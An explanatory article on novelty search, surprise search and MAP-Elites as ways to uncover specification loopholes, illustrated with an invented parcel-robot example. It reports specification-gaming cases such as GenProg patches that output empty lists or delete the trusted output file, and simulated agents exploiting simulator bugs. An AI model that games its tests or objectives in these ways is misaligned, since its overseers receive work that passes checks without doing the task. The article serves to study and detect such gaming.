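# Novelty and quality-diversity search for surprising behaviors that meet an objective

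## Satisfying a specification in a way nobody intended

Novelty search and quality-diversity search are families of search algorithms that return many solutions to a problem. An ordinary optimizer is a program that adjusts something, such as the shape of a part, a piece of code or a robot's controller, to raise a score, and returns the single best version it found. Novelty search ignores the score and looks for solutions that behave differently from those it has already found. Quality-diversity search uses the score, but collects many good solutions that behave differently from one another. Most of these algorithms come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that uses copying, mutation and selection, as in biological evolution.

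Engineers use quality-diversity algorithms mainly to explore. In *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) give the example of a six-legged robot. One run of such an algorithm can find ways for it to walk forward, backward and sideways, whereas an optimizer would look for a single gait. These algorithms may also help when a machine's task is badly specified. A test of success almost always leaves something out, so a behavior can pass in a way that the test's author never pictured and would not want. An algorithm that finds many different ways of passing seems like a good tool for finding such behaviors early.

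### Specifications, objectives and loopholes

A specification is a formal or programmed test that decides whether a behavior counts as success. It can be a suite of software tests or a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses a small grid world in which an agent must reach a goal square without stepping into a hole. It writes the core of the task as F goal ∧ G ¬hole, where F means "at some moment", G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Given a step-by-step record of one attempt, a computer can check whether the attempt satisfies the formula.

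An objective is the number that a search tries to raise, and it may differ from the specification. The simplest objective is 1 for a run that satisfies the specification and 0 for any other. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) lists this reward alongside alternatives such as the number of times a run has satisfied the specification. Such rewards usually depend on the whole run and can't be divided among its steps, so they give no guidance to a learner that has never succeeded. Designers therefore often derive a smoother score from the specification that rises as a run comes closer to satisfying it. In tasks like these, the search is for a good policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions.

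A loophole satisfies the specification in a way its author would reject on seeing it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gathered around sixty examples of artificial agents that met a task's literal specification without achieving its purpose. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks.

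### How a search improves a solution

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates and scores each with a fitness function (the field's term for an objective). It copies the high scorers with small random changes, sometimes splices two of them together, drops the low scorers and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of breeding a walking robot, where the experimenter might score each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls. A reinforcement learner improves a policy by trial and reward. Q-learning, Bacchiani's default method, keeps a table that estimates the total future reward for each possible action in each situation. After every step, the learner moves the relevant estimate a little toward the reward it just received plus its highest estimate for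 the new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, less often as training goes on.

Both procedures respond only to the number, so the author's intent affects them only as far as the number reflects it. Both also narrow their search as they go. The textbook chapter *Searching for / utilizing diversity* describes how an evolving population starts widely spread and gathers around the highest-scoring solutions, sometimes too early, so that it misses a good solution surrounded mostly by low-scoring ones. A single-objective run, in which an optimizer pursues only the objective, ends with one solution and discards everything else it tried.

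### The sorting program that returned an empty list

*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes GenProg, a program introduced in 2009 to repair C programs. The user supplies a buggy program and a set of test cases, including some that fail because of the bug. GenProg produces variants by deleting, copying and reordering code already in the program. It runs every variant on the tests, breeds from those that pass the most, and stops when one passes them all. The test suite is the specification, and the objective derived from it is the number of tests a variant passes.

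MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, reports in the lecture *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) that the repaired program always output the empty set. It passed every test because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Logicians say that such a condition holds vacuously. Bacchiani describes the same effect in temporal logic, where the rule "every request must eventually lead to a grant" is true of any run in which nobody makes a request. A full specification of sorting also requires the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, which the tests did not check. Weimer reports that GenProg produced a better repair when given more tests.

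The lecture describes several more such cases. Weimer's team had five tests for a small web server with a security hole in its code for handling POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. None of the tests exercised POST, and GenProg removed the feature. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a high-quality repair. In another project, the tests compared the program's output with a file of trusted output, and the winning variant deleted the trusted file and printed nothing. Weimer advises test writers to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass. This checklist is useful, but it covers only the tricks that somebody has already seen.

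*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) compares two counts of GenProg's successful repairs. In 2012 GenProg's own team counted 55 of 105 bugs as repaired because the patches passed the test suite. In 2015 Qi and colleagues also required that a patch be correct and acceptable to a developer, and counted 2. The difference does not mean that 53 patches exploited loopholes, since the stricter count depends on a judgment about what a developer would accept. Le Goues and colleagues think that the field's usual yardstick, the patch the developers themselves wrote, is too strict. Their example is a GenProg repair to a directory server that limits request tags to a maximum of 127, while the developers' fix has no such limit. The server defines only 30 tags, so the two patches behave identically in practice. They concede, however, that tests cover only part of what a program should do. For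 any partial specification, one can construct a program that satisfies it but fails the full, unwritten specification, so adding tests narrows the gap without closing it.

### Kinds of surprise

The GenProg repair surprised the people who saw it, and surprise is usually how experimenters notice a loophole. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as "observing an outcome that significantly differs from expectations", and stress that it depends on the experimenter's subjective experience. They asked researchers in digital evolution (evolution run inside a computer) for stories of surprise, received 90 submissions and published 32, grouped by what had been unexpected.

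In one large group of cases, the objective was wrong. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. The GenProg cases also belong in this group.

In another group of cases, the objective was reasonable but the software around it had a bug. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The controllers applied forces too large for the simulator to store, so the values rolled over to zero. With zero force on the plane and the pilot, the simulator recorded a very gentle landing. Krakovna and colleagues treat such bugs as another way to misspecify a task, because the designer has assumed something false about the simulator.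 The difference matters little to the person using the result, and both groups consist largely of loopholes.

The last relevant group contains legitimate solutions that nobody expected. (Lehman and colleagues add a fourth group, for results that resemble biology, which has little to do with specifications.) In one experiment, digital organisms followed a trail of nutrients but had no sensor for its end, so the experimenters assumed that even the best would take one step too many and incur a small penalty. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. This group also includes a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows.

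Krakovna and colleagues say that desirable and undesirable novel solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. They put the flipped Lego block at the undesirable end and at the other Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players and proved pivotal in the game. Whether a behavior is a loophole therefore depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the specification, so a person has to examine what the search produces. An experimenter who wanted an organism able to follow trails of any length, for example, might well have called the step counter a cheat.

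Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories, so their collection cannot show how often runs end in a surprise. They suggest surveying practitioners to find out. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome such as the empty list has been explained, that one would have predicted it.

### The parcel and the flower bed

A small invented example shows a difficulty that the anecdotes tend to hide. A robot must eventually get a parcel into zone D and must never enter a flower bed that lies in between. In the notation above, the specification is F parcel-in-D ∧ G ¬robot-in-bed. The owner also wants the job done quickly, so the objective is 0 for a run that breaks the formula and 1 − t/100 for a run that satisfies it in t seconds. Suppose the robot has three ways to succeed.

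| Behavior | Time | Score | Satisfies the specification | Owner's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the parcel round by the path | 40 s | 0.60 | yes | fine |
| Throw the parcel over the bed | 45 s | 0.55 | yes | would reject it |
| Drag the parcel along the wall | 70 s | 0.30 | yes | fine, if slow |

The throw meets the specification because the parcel ends up in zone D and the robot never drives into the bed. The owner, who may have crockery in the parcel, left this loophole because they never thought of throwing.

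A single-objective run that finds the best-scoring behavior returns the carry, which scores 0.60 to the throw's 0.55. The owner watches the robot take the path around, sees nothing wrong, and concludes that the specification is sound. Then someone leaves a skip across the path, which makes the carry impossible. A new run of the same optimizer on the same specification returns the throw, because it has the best remaining score. The drag, which the owner would have accepted, scores much lower.

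The sorting program was an easier case because its empty list earned the top score, as a correct repair would have, so GenProg could stop there and the researchers saw it. The throw scores 0.05 below the top, so the better the optimizer works, the more reliably it leaves the throw out. Ordinary optimization is good at exposing the highest-scoring loopholes. It exposes others when circumstances change or when a run gets stuck on a lower-scoring solution, and an owner could run the optimizer many times in the hope that this happens.

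### Telling two successes apart

Diverse search needs a way to tell two successes apart without relying on the score. In Bacchiani's grid world, the full formula also requires an agent that ever visits a square labeled "act" to visit one labeled "reset" later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One visits "act" and then "reset", and the other never visits "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but recording whether a path crosses "act" distinguishes them.

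Such a record is a very small behavior descriptor, a list of measurements that summarizes how a solution behaves rather than how well it scores. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues draw the same distinction, with a robot's trajectory as the descriptor and its distance to the target as the score. Descriptors can be much longer. For a mobile robot, *Searching for / utilizing diversity* suggests a histogram of everything the robot sensed, did and visited over several sample runs. *AutoQD* (2025) formally defines a descriptor as a function desc that assigns each policy π a point in a behavior space B, the set of all values the descriptor can take. For every point b in B, quality-diversity search looks for the policy with the highest objective among those for which desc(π) = b.

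The search stores the solutions it finds in an archive and draws on them for new attempts. According to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, the archive typically holds a few thousand solutions by the end. Methods differ in which solutions they keep, but a common rule is to keep the best one of each behavioral type.

In the parcel example, whether the throw stays in the archive depends on the descriptor used to define a type of behavior. If the descriptor is the greatest height the parcel reaches, the throw competes only with behaviors that send the parcel equally high, so it can stay in the archive even though the carry scores higher. If the descriptor is the parcel's final position, all three behaviors end at nearly the same point in zone D. The carry then takes that place in the archive, and the throw is missing from the results, as it was with the optimizer.

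The first question is whether diverse search finds behaviors like the throw that repeated runs of one optimizer would miss. The second is which descriptors let it do so. This is awkward to answer, because an owner who knew to measure the parcel's height would already have half imagined the throw and could have added a clause to forbid it.

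## Novelty search and the reward for unseen behavior

Novelty search rewards only new behavior, so it uses the specification only to decide when to stop. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, introduced the method in 2008 and described it fully in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They wanted to solve problems on which ordinary optimizers kept getting stuck, rather than to find loopholes, and they thought the objective itself often caused the optimizers to get stuck.

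### Deception

A problem is deceptive when raising the objective leads away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when one pulls. If the score is the distance between the two fingers, pulling seems right but achieves nothing. To escape, one must first push the fingers together, which lowers the score. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate states stepping stones, and an objective often doesn't reward them.

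The parcel robot could have the same problem. Its objective is 0 for every failed run, so the owner might switch to a smoother score that rises as the parcel ends up closer to zone D. A robot that pushes the parcel straight toward D gets stuck at the edge of the flower bed, perhaps two meters short. The path around the bed first leads away from D, so a robot that has learned only the first half of it finishes five meters away and scores worse. An evolutionary algorithm discards that robot and keeps refining the one stuck at the flower bed. Running the algorithm again does not help much, because the score is still misleading.

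Researchers already had remedies for this. One was to make similar solutions compete mainly with one another, which leaves room for unusual ones. Another was to train on a series of easier tasks, which works only if the designer already knows the intermediate steps. Lehman and Stanley object that the objective still guides the search under the first kind of remedy. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they argue more generally that most ambitious objectives do not reveal the steps that lead to them.

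Under their loose working definition, a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm would not solve it in a reasonable time, so "deceptive" means nearly the same as "hard". In practice, researchers learn that a problem is deceptive by running an optimizer and watching it fail.

### The algorithm, step by step

Novelty search changes an ordinary evolutionary algorithm in only one place, the score. Each round has five steps:

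1. Run every candidate and record what it does.
2. Reduce each record to a behavior descriptor.
3. Compute each candidate's novelty, which is the average distance from its descriptor to those of its k nearest neighbors in the current population and the archive.
4. Copy and mutate the candidates with the highest novelty, and drop those with the lowest.
5. Add a candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.

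Written as a formula, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor of x and dist is whatever measure of difference between two behaviors the user has chosen. The user also picks k by trial.

The distance compares behaviors rather than controllers because two controllers can have very different parameters and still do the same thing (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, *Quality Diversity*, 2016). The archive is there to stop the search from returning to behaviors it has already found, since the current population shows only where the search is now. *BR-NS* (2021) proposes a way to do without an archive, but notes that earlier attempts to measure novelty against the population alone were less reliable and covered the behavior space less evenly.

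In the parcel example, suppose that the descriptor is the share of the run during which the robot touches the parcel, and that k is 2. The archive holds three solutions, at 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, which all carry or drag the parcel nearly the whole way. A new robot lets go of the parcel halfway through its run, as a thrower might, so its descriptor is 0.50. Its two nearest neighbors are 0.38 and 0.40 away, so its novelty is the average, 0.39. Another new robot, at 0.91, is 0.01 away from both of its nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, only the first robot enters the archive.

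The throw, which the optimizer discarded as a runner-up, is now one of the most valuable solutions in the population. But a robot that drops the parcel on the path halfway through its run also has a descriptor of 0.50 and gets the same novelty score of 0.39. A robot that never touches the parcel scores even higher, at 0.89. Such useless behaviors lose their reward as the archive fills up. Once it holds two idle robots, a third scores 0. Lehman and Stanley describe the same process in a robot learning to walk. At first it is rewarded for falling over in new ways, but once it has used those up, it can do something new only by staying on its feet.

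Novelty search also doesn't reward improving a solution it has already found. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) identifies the inability to exploit discovered rewards as the method's main weakness. If the first successful throw takes 90 seconds, a faster throw earns nothing extra unless it also changes the share of time in contact. Lehman and Stanley suggest tuning the promising results with an ordinary optimizer.

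### The maze and the walking robot

Lehman and Stanley first tested the method on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that gave the rough direction of the goal. They compared two versions of the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, which starts with tiny networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. In one version, the score rose as the robot's final position got closer to the goal. In the other, the score was novelty, with the final position as the descriptor. As a control, they also ran NEAT with random scores. Each method had 40 runs per maze and up to 250,000 evaluations per run, and a robot succeeded if it finished within five units of the goal.

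In the easier maze, some dead ends led close to the goal. Novelty search and objective-based search both solved it in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and objective-based search needed 56,334. Random scoring solved it in 21 of 40 runs. In the harder maze, the robot had to pass through areas much farther from the goal before it could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, objective-based search in 3 (a later passage of the paper gives 4), and random scoring in 4, so the objective guided the search no better than random scoring did.

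The second test was a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its only sensors told it whether each foot was on the ground. Researchers often make this problem easier by forcing the legs to move symmetrically or rhythmically, but Lehman and Stanley did not. The descriptor was the position of the robot's center of mass, recorded once a second. Over 50 runs, the best controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for objective-based search. The best single walker covered 13.7 meters with novelty search and 6.8 meters with objective-based search. More than 40 percent of the objective-based runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. Presumably it had learned to lunge forward and fall, which gains some distance at once but does not lead to better walking.

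The differences are large, and the comparison was fair in that both versions used the same algorithm and settings. But the tasks suited novelty search. Lehman and Stanley designed the harder maze to be deceptive, and final position is an unusually helpful descriptor for a maze. Pugh and colleagues note that a robot that keeps reaching new final positions must eventually reach the exit. In a search for an unknown loophole, continued novelty doesn't guarantee success.

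The maze runs also give little evidence about variety among successes, because each run stopped at the first robot to reach the goal. Novelty search changed how often runs succeeded, but the typical successful robot went straight through the maze whichever method had produced it. The walkers did differ in style, since 80 percent of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, but the designers were hoping for that gait.

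### Uniform sampling of behavior space

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that novelty search, which does not head for the goal, behaves in the long run like uniform random sampling of the behavior space. Solutions in emptier regions score higher on novelty, so selection keeps moving the search out of crowded regions until the solutions are spread evenly. They found this model consistent with one classic novelty search experiment.

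Nobody can draw such a sample directly, because there is no simple way to work back from a behavior to a network that produces it. For example, an engineer can't simply pick "a network that touches the parcel 50 percent of the time". Picking networks at random gives a very uneven sample of behaviors, since most random networks do nothing useful.

The chance of finding a loophole therefore depends less on how rare it is among controllers and more on how much of the behavior space it occupies. Suppose that one random controller in a million throws the parcel, but that robots which throw it have contact shares anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. Random sampling would need about a million tries to find one. Under uniform sampling, a tenth of all solutions fall in that range. Some of these are robots that drop the parcel halfway, and novelty search does not favor throwers over droppers. If one in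 a thousand of the solutions in this range is a throw that lands in zone D, then one solution in 10,000 overall is the loophole, and a search of 250,000 evaluations would find it about 25 times.

Uniform sampling is less likely to find a loophole that occupies a small region of the behavior space. If the region takes up a share p of the space, n independent uniform draws hit it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. About 2,300 draws give a 90 percent chance of hitting a region that covers a thousandth of the space, but 250,000 draws give only a 22 percent chance of hitting one that covers a millionth. Regions shrink quickly as the descriptor gets longer, so a loophole that needs a particular tenth of the range on each of six measurements occupies only a millionth of the space.

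These figures are optimistic because the theory describes the long run, and real searches may stop well before their samples are evenly spread. However, *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports that long after novelty search has reached the edges of its behavior space, it still produces solutions whose mutated copies spread widely and evenly over the reachable behaviors. The search may therefore later find a small region that it missed early on.

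Some loopholes may also be hard to reach because a small change to a policy can cause a jump in the outcome. In *Selection-Expansion*, Chenu, Perrin and colleagues (2021) compared diversity-seeking algorithms with motion planners, the programs robots use to find a route through space. They found that the diversity-seeking algorithms explored like planners only when similar policies led to similar outcomes. Otherwise, performance depended heavily on details such as which policies the algorithm discarded. Robert Feldt's aircraft simulator had such a jump, because an excessive braking force rolled over to zero and produced a perfect landing. A slightly smaller force would have wrecked the plane, so neighboring behaviors gave no sign that a perfect landing was close.

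### When the behavior space is too large

Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to struggle when there are too many ways for behavior to be new. They tested this by removing two of the outer walls from the harder maze, which let the robot drive into a large empty area. Novelty search solved this open maze in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 40 when the walls were in place. Objective-based search solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs. In the closed maze, the robot has to learn to get around walls to reach new places, but in the open one it can keep reaching them by driving off in slightly different directions.

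Uniform sampling explains the result well. The empty area is part of the behavior space, and a search that spreads its solutions evenly puts most of them there. The same would happen with the parcel robot if the descriptor were its final position and the garden had no fence.

Long descriptors do not always cause the same problem, even though each added measurement multiplies the number of possible behaviors. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position at up to 200 moments (400 numbers) instead of only at the end, novelty search still solved the closed maze about as fast. They credit NEAT, which tries small networks first and so produces simple, regular behaviors before chaotic ones. Another reason may be that a robot could still succeed by any route, so success did not require particular values for the first 199 positions. Novelty search would not have this advantage when looking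 for a loophole that depends on a precise sequence of events.

A less detailed descriptor did little harm as long as it still distinguished distant places. Lehman and Stanley laid grids over the maze and treated all final positions in the same square as identical. Of 960 runs with grids of different sizes, only four failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The slowest grid had 16 squares and took about three times as long as the original descriptor. When they used distance to the goal as the descriptor instead, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. This descriptor treated robots on opposite sides of the maze as identical if they were equally far from the goal, which hid places the search needed to pass through.

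The success of novelty search therefore depends on how easily it can produce new behaviors that have nothing to do with the task. Lehman and Stanley think that physical tasks often limit such behaviors, because a body can move only in so many ways. They doubt that novelty search would work directly on pattern classification, such as sorting images into categories, where nothing limits behavior as walls and gravity do. Programs that produce text seem to have a similar problem, because they can always print another string. One remedy Lehman and Stanley suggest is a minimal criterion, a condition that a solution must meet to stay in the search.

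### Surprise search

Novelty search keeps an archive of past behaviors and avoids repeating them, which can make it discard a robot with a new skill. Suppose that early robots dropped the parcel halfway, and several of them entered the archive with descriptors near 0.50. Much later, the controllers become sophisticated enough to throw it. The first thrower also has a descriptor of about 0.50, so its novelty is close to zero, and the search discards it.

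Surprise search, which Georgios Yannakakis and Antonios Liapis proposed in 2016, compares each solution with a prediction instead of with past solutions. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2018) describes how it works in a maze. For each of the last two generations, the algorithm sorts the robots' final positions into 200 clusters. It then extends a line from the center of each older cluster through the center of the matching newer one to predict where that cluster will go next. A robot's surprise score is its average distance from the two nearest predictions. These predictions may lie where no robot can reach, such as outside the maze.

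Suppose that in the parcel example the average robot touched the parcel 80 percent of the time two generations ago and 85 percent in the last generation. With a single cluster, surprise search predicts a descriptor of 0.90 for the next generation. A thrower at 0.50 gets a surprise score of 0.40, however many earlier robots had the same descriptor. If the archive already held robots at 0.49 and 0.51, the thrower's novelty with k = 2 would be only 0.01. Surprise search can therefore return to a region the population has left and reward behavior that has already appeared many times. "Surprise" here means deviation from the predicted behavior. This is narrower than its meaning in the anecdotes about digital evolution, where the experimenter was surprised.

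Gravina and colleagues compared the two ideas on 60 mazes, chosen from more than 800 that a program had generated. Objective-based search had failed to solve any of the 60 in 50 runs per maze. Novelty search with local competition, an existing quality-diversity method, had solved each at least once in 50 runs. That method rewards a solution both for novelty and for getting closer to the goal than its neighbors in behavior space. The researchers then ran each method 50 times per maze, or 3,000 runs per method, with up to 150,000 evaluations per run.

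| What the search rewarded | Runs that reached the goal | Share of 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | 149 | 5.0% |
| Surprise, and local competition | 344 | 11.5% |
| Novelty, and local competition | 400 | 13.3% |
| Novelty, surprise and local competition as three separate goals | 405 | 13.5% |
| A weighted sum of novelty and surprise, and local competition | 451 | 15.0% |

The best method gave novelty a weight of 0.7 and surprise a weight of 0.3. Adding surprise to novelty helped, but replacing novelty with surprise gave worse results. Local competition had a larger effect than either change, raising novelty search's success count from 149 to 400. Gravina and colleagues also tested the methods without local competition on the ten easiest mazes, where surprise search needed fewer evaluations than novelty search.

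They think surprise helps by letting the search revisit earlier behaviors, though they admit this is hard to prove. Two findings support this. When they added an archive of past behaviors, which discourages going back, the performance of surprise search dropped sharply. The surprise-driven searches also produced larger networks, as one would expect if the searches returned to earlier behaviors late in the run, when networks had grown.

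The choice of mazes guaranteed that the objective would fail, so the experiment cannot show how often it fails in general. The choice also favored novelty search with local competition, so the combined method's win over it is more impressive. But the margin is modest, and the combined method still failed in 85 percent of its runs. In a third of the mazes, the existing method had succeeded only once in 50 attempts, and success on those is largely a matter of luck, according to the paper. As in the 2011 experiment, each run stopped at its first success, so the results do not show whether surprise leads to a wider range of successful behaviors.

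A related method predicts single steps instead of whole behaviors. In *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to predict a policy's next observation from its current observation and action, and they reward policies more when the network's errors are larger. As the network learns about a part of the environment, its errors there shrink, and so does the reward. The method needs no behavior descriptor, which helps when nobody knows what to measure. It outperformed the quality-diversity methods they tried in their mazes and simulated robots. A simulator bug like Feldt's should produce a large prediction error the first time a policy triggers it, but they did not test for bugs, and a policy would still have to trigger the bug by chance before being rewarded for it.

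## MAP-Elites and the archive of best solutions by type

MAP-Elites sorts solutions into behavioral types and keeps the best one of each type. It therefore rewards new behaviors, as novelty search does, but also better versions of behaviors it has already found. It is the most widely used quality-diversity algorithm, and *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first full account of it. According to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, Meta has used it to find adversarial prompts for its language model Llama 3, and Google has used it in AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for new mathematical results.

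### How the archive fills up

The user chooses an objective and a behavior descriptor, then divides the range of each measurement into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, which has room for one solution. The solution in a cell is called its elite. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Create some random solutions, run each one, and put it in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several land in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
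2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a new solution by changing its elite slightly, sometimes mixing in parts of another elite.
3. Run the new solution and record its descriptor and score.
4. If the matching cell is empty, store the new solution there. If the cell already has an elite, replace it only if the new solution scores higher.
5. Return to step 2 until the time or computing budget runs out.

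Quality-diversity search aims to find the best solution for every descriptor value. This is impossible when a continuous descriptor has infinitely many values, so MAP-Elites looks for the best solution in each cell instead. Some cells may stay empty because the search never reaches them, and others because no solution fits them. For example, a robot of a certain height and weight may be physically impossible.

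The archive also supplies the parents of new solutions, so mediocre elites can serve as stepping stones. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in an experiment with small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Most elites came from parents in nearby cells, but the full lineages of four randomly chosen elites crossed large parts of the map.

### When a loophole stays in the archive

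Step 4 determines whether a loophole appears in the final archive. An optimizer that returns its best result returns a loophole only if no other solution it tried scored higher. In MAP-Elites, the score in a cell can only rise, so the final archive contains a loophole only if no other solution the search found in the same cell scored higher. If two solutions tie, the earlier one stays.

In the parcel example, the descriptor is again the share of the run during which the robot touches the parcel, and a successful run ends when the parcel reaches zone D. The owner divides the range of possible shares into five equal intervals.

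| Contact share | Solutions found, with scores | Elite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Stand idle (0) | Stand idle |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | None | None |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Drop the parcel on the path (0), throw it (0.55) | Throw |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | None | None |
| 0.8 to 1 | Drag the parcel (0.30), carry it (0.60) | Carry |

The throw has a contact share of 0.5 and the carry has 0.9, so they never compete and the archive keeps both. Novelty search gave the throw and the dropped parcel the same reward, but MAP-Elites keeps the throw because it scores higher. The drag also has a contact share of 0.9 and loses to the carry, although the owner would have accepted it, so the archive doesn't list every way to succeed.

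The throw can still lose its place in the archive. Suppose the search later finds a robot that shoves the parcel along the path, lets it slide, and shoves it again. The robot takes 42 seconds, which scores 0.58, and its contact share is 0.45. It replaces the throw, and the owner sees only a harmless shove. Ten intervals instead of five would have kept the two behaviors separate. A different descriptor could also have done so, but one that ignores what makes the throw unusual would hide it however fine the intervals were.

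The example also shows that a longer search can make an archive less useful for finding loopholes, because the search has more time to find an acceptable solution that beats the loophole in its cell. Mouret and Clune suggest a variant that stores several solutions per cell. An owner could also save every successful solution that the search discards, but would then have more to inspect.

### Coverage and QD-score

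Researchers usually compare archives with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution. (Mouret and Clune count only the cells that are possible to fill, which they estimate from all the runs they have.) QD-score is the sum of the scores of all elites:

QD-score = Σ f(elite of cell c), over all filled cells c

Filling a cell with a negative score would lower the total, so researchers often shift all scores upward first to make them non-negative. They may also divide the total by the number of cells, so that a grid doesn't score higher just because it has more cells.

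In the table above, the archive covers three of five cells, so its coverage is 60 percent. Its QD-score is 0 + 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, or 0.23 per cell. When the shove replaces the throw, coverage stays the same and QD-score rises to 1.18. By both measures, the archive is at least as good as before, but it no longer contains the loophole. Coverage also counts the idle robot, which fails the specification. An algorithm that scores high on either measure explores and improves well, so it is more likely to find a loophole, but it may not keep it in the archive.

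Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, object that these measures depend on the chosen grid and do not check whether the archive has the kind of diversity a user needs. They propose a test in which a simulated robot learns to reach the center of an open maze. The researchers then block the maze's openings in 16 ways, each of which leaves one route to the goal, run the stored controllers in each blocked maze, and record the best result. This test can detect a missing strategy even when the descriptor doesn't measure it, but someone has to think of the routes first.

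### Robots one voxel thick

In one of Mouret and Clune's experiments, the archive exposed something close to a loophole. They evolved simulated soft robots, each built from up to 1,000 small cubes, or voxels, in a 10 × 10 × 10 space. A voxel could be empty, stiff bone, soft tissue, or one of two kinds of muscle. The objective was the distance covered in ten simulated seconds. The descriptor measured the share of voxels that were bone and the share of the space that was filled, and the map had 128 × 128 cells.

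The maps showed a narrow strip of fast robots, each filling about 7 percent of the space. They were upright sheets one voxel thick that moved unusually well because of a quirk in the simulator. The researchers had chosen to measure bone because earlier runs rarely used it, and size because it interested them, so they weren't looking for a simulator fault. The sheets stayed in the archive because they were the best robots that small. If bone had been the only measurement, they would have had to beat robots of every size.

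Mouret and Clune think finding the sheets with ordinary optimizers might have taken hundreds or thousands of runs, whereas the strip stood out in every map. They did not test this estimate. They compared eight finished MAP-Elites runs with seven runs of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and five runs of one that also rewarded diversity. MAP-Elites had much higher coverage, but its best robot was not significantly faster than those of the other two algorithms. Within the cells that each algorithm filled, MAP-Elites did worse, because it spread the same number of trials over many more cells. Mouret and Clune call their data preliminary.

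### An archive full of variants

The soft robots also show how repetitive an archive can be. In one column of a map, a two-legged design gradually changes from a fast, flexible body like a rabbit's to a slow one with a heavy shell like a turtle's, while its basic way of walking stays the same. Mouret and Clune regard such smooth changes as a success because they let a user see how bone affects speed, but much of the map is redundant for someone looking for different strategies.

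The parcel robot can fill most of its archive with a single strategy by waiting before it picks up the parcel. The carry takes 40 seconds, and the robot touches the parcel for 36 of them, so waiting first lowers the share of time it spends touching it.

| Wait before the carry | Contact share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5 s | Just under 0.8 | Just under 0.55 |
| Just over 20 s | Just under 0.6 | Just under 0.40 |
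| Just over 50 s | Just under 0.4 | Just under 0.10 |

These waits put the same carry into three more cells. The ordinary carry and an idle robot fill the rest, so the archive has 100 percent coverage but contains only one way of delivering a parcel.

The throw still takes the middle cell, with 0.55 to the waiting carry's 0.40, but only because the objective gives faster successes a higher score. If the owner had scored every success as 1 and every failure as 0, the two would tie, and the search would keep whichever it found first. That would probably be the waiting carry, which needs only a small change to the ordinary carry. A graded objective can therefore help keep a loophole in the archive, as long as the loophole scores higher than the trivial variants in its cell.

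### Archives without a grid

Novelty search with local competition, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2011, predates MAP-Elites and has no fixed cells. It scores each solution on novelty and on performance relative to its 15 nearest neighbors, and it favors solutions with the best trade-offs between the two. The archive grows as in novelty search, so its regions form during the search.

Early in a run, a solution's nearest neighbors may behave very differently from it. If the archive holds only carries with a contact share near 0.9, the first throw is compared with carries and loses, and only its high novelty keeps it in the search. Mouret and Clune also note that the algorithm must search for neighbors each generation, while MAP-Elites only looks up one cell, and that the algorithm has more settings to tune by hand. In their retina experiment, with 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites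 had higher coverage and better scores.

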